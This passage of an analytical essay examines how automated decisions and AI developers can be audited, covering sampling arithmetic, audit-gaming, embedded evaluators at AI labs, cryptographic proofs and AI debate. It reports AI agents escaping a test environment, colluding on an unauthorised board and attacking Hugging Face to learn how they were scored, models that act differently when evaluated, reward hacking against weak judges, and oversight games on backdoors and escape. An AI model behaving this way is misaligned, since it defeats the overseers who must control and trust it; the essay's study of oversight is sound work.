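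More people could appeal. According to the research organisation KFF, Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, although insurers changed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Several services now use AI to draft these appeals, but their advertised success rates are hard to interpret because people who seek help may have better cases than those who don't.

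Automated legal help can be unreliable. DoNotPay began by helping drivers contest parking tickets and later called itself a robot lawyer. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Courts in many countries have also caught people citing precedents that chatbots had invented.

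Making appeals easy to file could also overwhelm the people who hear them. In the benefits system that wrongs 20,000 people out of 2,000,000, 5,000 appeals chosen at random corrected about 50 errors. If every claimant had an assistant that spotted 80% of the wrong decisions but raised a false alarm over 5% of the right ones, the assistants would generate 16,000 good appeals and 99,000 bad ones. Hearing 5,000 of these at random each year would correct about 700 errors, but one year's appeals would take 23 years to hear. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same number of hearings would correct about 3,100. Even with excellent assistants, most errors would remain uncorrected if the assistants only helped people one at a time.

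An assistant could do much more by comparing cases. If thousands of claimants with irregular wages used the same one, it might find the faulty formula that had harmed them all, as the Citizens Advice staff found the bad insurance. But whoever ran it would hold a detailed record of people's incomes, illnesses and grievances, which the benefits office might want to see. If everyone relied on the same assistant, any problem it missed would also go unnoticed.

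An agency's own AI assistant is a poor choice for help with contesting the agency's decisions. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The same year, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. An assistant from an independent company is better, but that company may also sell software to the agency or hope to do so.

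Legal aid may be a better model. Governments paid the lawyers who challenged Robodebt, but those lawyers' duty was to their clients. A government could fund an assistant in the same way and let a legal aid service or a union choose and run it. The claimant would still find it hard to tell whether the assistant had left out her best argument, but the legal aid service could check for such omissions by testing the assistant on old cases where the service already knows the right answer.

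## Who can audit a controlling system on the public's behalf?

A legal aid service can test an assistant on old cases because it holds the files. A benefits office is harder for outsiders to test because it holds the files and employs the people who understand them. An auditor acting for the public needs access to those files and must be able to choose which ones to read, and someone must be able to act on what she finds.

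### How many cases are enough?

The number of decisions a system makes is less of an obstacle to auditing it than it looks. Suppose a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and an auditor wants a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. Each case she picks at random has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. She needs 299 cases whether a benefits system makes 2 million decisions a year or 2 billion, and would still need about 260 for a small office that makes 1,000.

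Rare faults require much larger samples. The sample has to be roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault that wrongs only 200 of the 2,000,000 claimants takes about 30,000 cases to find, and one that occurs once in a million decisions is beyond any audit by hand. This is a serious limit if people most fear a rare disaster. The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake in the sample. If she recognises half, she needs 598 cases. If she recognises none, no amount of checking will help, as with the inspection threshold.

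### Passing an audit without deserving to

If the office picks the 299 files, it can take them all from the 1,980,000 decisions it got right. A crude selection would look odd, perhaps because it included nobody with irregular wages. But *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test its full data would fail. Statistical checks missed some of these samples, especially if the company knew which checks to expect. The paper advises auditors to choose the cases themselves and to take larger samples, which are harder to manipulate.

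Choosing the test cases doesn't help an auditor if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The cars ran their pollution controls fully in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. Regulators could have run many more laboratory tests without noticing. Engineers at West Virginia University found the excess by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road. The engineers had no power over Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults for more than a year and confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

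The same thing can happen when an auditor sees a platform only through a channel the platform set up for audits. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), the platform can send compliant answers through that channel, and the audit then certifies only the channel. A second source of data, even an imperfect one, gives the auditor something to check those answers against, as the drive on the open road did.

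An auditor can also slip in questions whose true answers she already knows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that this will catch a platform altering its answers. If the platform alters 20 of 1,000 answers and she knows the true answers to 10 of the questions, she has about an 18% chance of catching it. She would need to know about 150 to have a 95% chance. The paper instead recommends an audit designed so that the platform cannot tailor its changes to her questions.

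A company can also behave honestly during the audit and change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this can do. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves half of each. After the audit, it switches to a program that gives the same answers in every audited case but favours one group in all the others. To favour that group completely, the lender would have to reverse *N* = 1,000 decisions, made up of the group's 500 refusals and the other group's 500 approvals. If the auditor checked *B* cases and each group has *s* members, the lender can open a gap in approval rates of (*N* − *B*)/*s*. If the auditor checked 299 cases, the gap is 701/1,000, or about 70 percentage points, even if she chose the best possible cases.

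This is a worst case, because it assumes that the lender can build any program it likes and that nobody checks again. In the paper's experiments with ordinary models, the manipulation was smaller than the theory allows. Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, against a sufficiently flexible model, no way of choosing questions beats choosing at random. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses a rule that constrains the platform slightly, by forbidding it to answer the same question differently later. A simpler remedy is to return and sample the lender's real decisions, which would almost certainly expose a gap of 70 points. This works only if the lender cannot doctor its records first, and cryptographic proofs may help prevent that.

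An AI model may cheat on an audit without anyone intending it to, whereas somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that cheated. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. An honest company could therefore give an honest auditor a misleading system. Full access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, does not solve the problem. The best answer is probably to examine what the system did in real use, which requires access to the company's records.

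### Three kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm the company hires | Often good, within the agreed scope | Weak, since the company can hire someone else next time | Publicity, if the contract allows it |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fairly strong, though politicians set its budget | Fines, recalls and bans |
| An outside researcher | Whatever is public, or the law opens up | Strong, though the company can sue or cut off access | Publicity |

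An audit that the company pays for can be useful. In 2020 researchers examined pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants, and the company helped them with its code. Pymetrics promised that no group's success rate would be less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. According to Kun, the team checked whether pymetrics tested for this properly and whether human error or an attacker could corrupt the process, and concluded that the company had passed. Pymetrics would have had 30 days to fix any fault before the team published it. The audit examined only fairness, so it did not establish that the software picked good workers. Kun also reports a warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable when it isn't.

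Regulators can do more with what they find. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for misusing children's data. Rost rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can recall it. Most of these devices do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, so the agency's reviewers can still judge them. Generative AI devices would be harder to judge, and the agency had not yet authorised any.

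Outside researchers are the auditors most exposed to retaliation. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had collected data for reports critical of the company. A judge dismissed the case the next year and said that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but a small organisation might not have survived the legal bills.

### New York's hiring law

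Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, employers who use software to screen job candidates must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias by race and sex every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audit reports and notices at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

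The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that description, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover.

The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but few people can complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. Even a proper audit has limited consequences, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to stop using software found to be biased.

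### Researchers and X

The European Union has tried to give outside researchers access to platform data without relying on the platforms' goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers study their public data. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply for non-public data, such as data on how a platform recommends posts. A platform can object that this would expose a trade secret, but a national regulator rules on the objection.

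On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect the data themselves, and X put unnecessary barriers in the way of those who applied for it. The other two breaches concerned its blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The decision penalised X for obstructing researchers, which the researchers had no power to do themselves.

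Enforcement was slow, though, coming two years after the Commission opened its investigation. A researcher studying how X handled an election during that time might not have had an answer until after the winners took office. The right also covers only research into certain risks within the EU, but it is still better than letting the platform decide who may study it.

### What access reveals about AI developers

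Most outside tests of the strongest AI systems have resembled Volkswagen's laboratory emissions tests more than tests on the road. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators have typically questioned a model through an external interface before its release. This tells them little about how the developer uses the model inside the company.

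In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but the reasoning is sound.

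OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on site, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Nobody could have learned this by questioning the finished model.

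The investigators had only six days on site. As Charnock and colleagues report, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to their report as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Random sampling would not have solved this, because a few hundred messages would show what the agents usually discussed, but finding out who planned an attack requires following particular conversations from beginning to end.

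Access to a company's internal documents shows an outsider what the company already knows. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a report by the AI company Anthropic, the reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By contrast, in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

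ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. A government can investigate a break-in that its own staff notice. If they miss it, the government depends on the developer to disclose it, and the developer can do that only if its own monitoring detected the break-in.

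### Who can make the developers open up?

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions. One provision requires each developer to publish a framework describing its own approach to catastrophic risks. An audit could therefore show that a company had followed its framework without showing that the framework was adequate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for independent external evaluators, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

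California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Private bodies can pay for expertise that a state agency lacks, but developers might shop around for the easiest certificate, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

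In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external auditors but is voluntary. Federal law might reduce what states can require. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, though he also says it has some good provisions.

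So far, the power to sanction has come from government agencies and courts. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to produce documents that its evaluators have never seen, but a lawsuit begins after the harm and may take years.

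### The embedded evaluators

Earlier that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

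Ten days later Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Newer evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs permission to publish.

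OpenAI named four assessors in November, and its terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's own tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher says that none of the assessors has access to the internal messaging system. Apollo's team may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else.

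Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also prevent it from publishing what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a real protection because readers will at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise, and on this evidence he is right. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, but this does not commit it to giving them fuller access.

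Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say on much of what its assessors examine. By that standard Anthropic's arrangement is not fully independent either, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay in place continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and get reasons for any refusal. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board, and to a government body if that fails. Referral to a government body matters most, because an evaluator who can only publish depends on others to act on the report. Inspectors in other industries have stronger backing. An American slaughterhouse, for instance, cannot lawfully operate without a government inspector.

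### People on the inside

Employees often know where to look for fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Paying whistleblowers does seem to help, but the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it doesn't show who is best at finding the rest.

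A tip can also reduce the number of cases an auditor must check. Finding a fault that wrongs 200 of 2,000,000 claimants takes about 30,000 random cases. If a clerk tells the auditor that the fault affects only one group of 20,000 people, then it has wronged 1% of that group, and 299 random cases from the group are enough.

Since January 2026, California has protected staff responsible for safety at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger, but the protection does not cover many other employees who might see one. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is also a poor route for a whistleblower, because an employee who is not on the approved list cannot discuss anything substantive with the assessors without OpenAI learning of it.

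OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, any OpenAI employee thinking of speaking to an assessor will have noticed them.

### Who audits the auditors?

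An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't say which helped most.

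AI developers have not adopted this model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but a small evaluator paid the same way might not be. OpenAI reportedly explored buying Goodfire, one of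 its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire hopes to sell its technology to several AI developers.

Grants give an evaluator more freedom. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so developers have a legitimate reason to restrict what it can take away.

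Public inspectors also need oversight. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner who had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. California's AB 1405, a bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help identify bad auditors, but someone would still have to notice that an audit was bad.

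A supervisor can test how well an auditor recognises errors by planting known ones among the files. If the supervisor plants 20 and the auditor finds 10, she probably recognises about half of such errors and should read 598 cases instead of 299. If she finds none, her clean report on the other files is very weak evidence that they are free of errors. The supervisor can plant only the kinds of error that somebody already understands, so an auditor could find all 20 and still miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

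## Can a weaker party verify the work of a stronger one?

An auditor can sometimes find out that someone is making a mistake without being able to recognise the mistake. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks her whether he did. She will always be right if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time. Someone who was bluffing would have a 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20) chance of getting 20 answers right in a row.

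The test depends on a precise claim, secret random questions and repetition. If he swapped the balls every other time, his friend could learn the pattern, and if he asked only once, half of all bluffers would pass. The claim has to be precise because the test shows only that she can tell the balls apart. She would do just as well with two red balls if she could see a scratch on one of them.

### How a weak computer can check a strong one

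In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of test into a general method, the interactive proof. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, tries to convince a verifier, who has little computing power but can ask randomly chosen questions. The method must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim while giving a liar almost no chance of passing off a false one.

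Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Running an AI model mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of the answer. The verifier makes a random column of 10,000 zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and separately multiplies it by the claimed answer. The two results always agree if the answer is right, and differ at least half the time if any number in it is wrong. Each test takes about 300 million steps, so 20 tests take 0.6% of the original work, and a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing them all.

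In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a fast verifier can interrogate an untrusted prover to check the answers to exactly those questions that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long that took. The result is known as IP = PSPACE. One such question is whether White can force a win within a moderate number of moves on a chessboard of any given size. In principle, then, a beginner with a laptop could check a far stronger machine's claim that White can force such a win, without becoming any better at chess.

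The verifier turns the question into algebra. The prover claims that a long sum has a certain value and supports the claim with a formula for part of the sum. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and other simple curves meet only a few times, so a false formula disagrees with the true one almost everywhere. The verifier picks a point at random and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. A prover who lied at the start almost certainly has to lie again about a shorter sum. The process repeats until the verifier can work out what remains.

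Shamir's prover may need more computing power than anyone will ever have. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a version that keeps the prover's extra work manageable for many ordinary computations. The verifier doesn't need to understand why the answer is right, so the method can work even when the prover understands far more than the verifier, but only for claims as exact as an equation.

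### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A benefits office could make an exact claim of this kind by stating that it used the same formula for everyone. It could publish the formula, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that people could still wonder whether the office had used it in their own case. Some rules, such as how a tax office chooses whom to investigate, also need to stay secret.

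Two cryptographic tools can deal with this. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The office combines its formula with a secret random number, turns them into a short code and publishes it. Nobody can work out the formula from the code, and the office cannot later find a different formula that fits it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else, just as the colour-blind man became convinced without learning which ball was red.

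The office would commit to its formula before anyone applied, and to each claimant's data when it made a decision. It would then prove to the claimant, in zero knowledge, that the committed formula, applied to her data, gives the decision she received. She could check this on her phone. If a judge later ordered the office to reveal the formula, everyone could confirm that it was the one the office had used. Kroll and colleagues call this property "procedural regularity", meaning that the office made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. The announcement can be a commitment, so the public need not see the rules.

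Commitments would also stop a lender from passing a fairness audit and then switching to another program. If the lender had committed to the audited program and had to prove that each later decision came from that program, its proofs would fail after the switch. Ordinary computer logs are easy to rewrite, but a simpler version of this method could have helped a branch manager in a dispute with the Post Office. If the Post Office had given her a commitment to her accounts every evening, she could have shown that somebody had altered the record afterwards.

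Decisions that involve chance need extra care because a rigged result can look as random as a fair one. The United States awards some visas by lottery, and a corrupt official could rerun the draw until his friends won. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that a computer can try thousands or millions of draws in minutes. One remedy is for the official to commit to a secret number before entries close and combine it with a number that somebody draws in public afterwards. He then can't choose the result, and nobody else can predict it.

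*AUDIT* applies the same tools to secret surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions, prove in zero knowledge that these were consistent with one another, and jointly calculate public totals without revealing any single case. This would be an improvement on an inspector's word, but it covers only recorded actions, and an agency running a programme like Tempora could leave the programme out of its records.

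### What the proofs cost

A proof about a simple benefits formula takes little computation, but a proof about a large AI model has taken a great deal. The zkLLM system was the first to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), this took just under 15 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. Checking a proof is much faster than making one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

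The time required has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a faster processor. The system does not yet hide the model, but a rival system, FlashProve, does so in a similar amount of time per parameter in use.

Suppose the benefits office used a language model for its 2,000,000 decisions a year, and each involved 2,048 tokens. At zkLLM's speed, proving them all for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 50 processors working all year. At Sable's speed, two or three processors could do it for a model with 32 billion parameters. Proof is therefore becoming affordable for a public agency, although, as *zkComposer* (2026) stresses, it still takes far more computation than running the model. A company that answers billions of questions with a much larger model would need far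 more processors.

The office could save more by committing to every decision and proving only those an auditor picked afterwards. If it did not know which 299 she would choose, it would have to make all of them provable. *Towards Verifiable AI* uses a related shortcut inside the model. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then opens only a few for checking. This makes the proof larger, and it reveals some of the model's parameters, which a company might refuse to accept.

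### Two experts and a judge

Most questions about a government call for human judgment and can't be solved like equations. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for such questions called debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which answer is right. Similarly, a beginner at chess may not be able to tell whether White is winning, but she can ask two grandmasters to play out the position and see who gets checkmated.

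"AI Safety via Debate" also proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can correctly settle any question in PSPACE. Shamir's verifier can settle the same questions, but only by doing algebra, while the judge of a debate only has to understand the final point of disagreement.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), the judge also has very little to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (yes-or-no facts). That is 23 bits for a calculation of about a million steps, and doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

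Suppose Alice, an AI system, has written a large program, and Bob claims that one function gives the wrong result. Alice defends it by citing the manual for some borrowed code, and Bob replies that the office runs a different version. The judge can check which version the office runs without understanding the program.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The debaters must compete, since two systems that colluded could agree not to mention a flaw. The judge must get the final small question right. The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw, which can be difficult because a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hundreds of hard ones. Both sides then know there is a mistake, but neither can locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen in experiments with human debaters.

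*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this problem in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each of Alice's smaller claims a probability of being true, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give her claims low probabilities and she can't show that he is being unreasonable.

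Some correct arguments lose as a result. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 independent true claims. If Bob reasonably gives each a probability of 99%, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small changes in probability. Rejecting a good argument is usually safer than accepting a bad one, but a benefits office that rejected every unstable argument would turn down some people with unusual cases. An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

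### How well do real judges do?

The experiments have mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. A minister with only one AI adviser would also be in that position.

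Debate has worked best when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judges could not read, although the debaters could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate also helped human and model judges when AI systems did the arguing. In both studies, quotations supplied some of the information the judges lacked. In other experiments that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, so that the judge was only less capable. Debate then no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that debate may be less useful to a forum that has all the documents but cannot understand them.

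Later evidence is more encouraging for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics and ensured that about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy had no such effect. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so debate mostly brought misinformed people up to slightly better than chance.

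Combining judges helped more. When people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, the right answer won 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting the judges discuss the case with one another added nothing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels made up of copies of one model lost accuracy when they had to reach a consensus, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. A forum using debate would do better to count independent votes than to ask for a unanimous verdict.

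Training is a harder test, because a system in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. When the solver worked alone, it learned what the judge would accept, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because on a real task nobody would have the correct answers to tell them when to stop training.

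To get this result, the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Adding an opponent can help the judge catch lies, but it also adds a second party with a reason to mislead.

AI companies do not seem to rely on these oversight methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading developer using one in production.

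### What happens as the gap grows?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it, and gave both sides Elo scores, the ratings used to predict chess results. If the stronger system's score is *d* points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

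| Stronger system's lead at the game (Elo points) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

A lead in general ability does not always produce an equal lead at a particular game. For example, two very strong players always draw at noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues therefore had language models of different strengths play four games against each other, and used the results to estimate what would happen if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general ability. They took the general ability scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

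| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, debate gives the judge hardly any advantage over guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin would succeed half the time. Debate's success rate is far higher than those of the other three games, but random players almost never win those games. As the gap widens, the estimated rates generally fall further, except that debate's levels off at about 50%.

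These estimates already assume help from systems in between. A trusted system checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, up to the strongest. Smaller steps are often safer, but every step has to succeed. If each had a 90% chance, five in a row would all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues point out that risk also compounds over time. If people had to bring a new system under control each year, with a 10% chance of permanently failing, they would more likely than not lose control within seven years.

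The exact percentages deserve little trust. The models dated from early 2025 or before and covered a range of only 274 points, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. They misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and their malicious code was often obvious to people. The comparison between games is more useful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage, so training a system specifically to judge may help. In the code game, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the overseer did, but mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor, and they were no better at hiding it.

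### What a proof leaves out

A perfect proof would not have stopped Robodebt. The department applied the same averaging formula to people across the country and could have proved this in zero knowledge for every debt, but the formula was unlawful. The proof would also have made the formula's secrecy easier to defend, because ministers could have said that mathematics guaranteed equal treatment. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is good policy, and suggest that computer scientists can also prove some further properties, such as that a lender's formula ignores race. But a formula that ignores race can still use a postcode that reveals it, so somebody has to decide which properties are worth proving.

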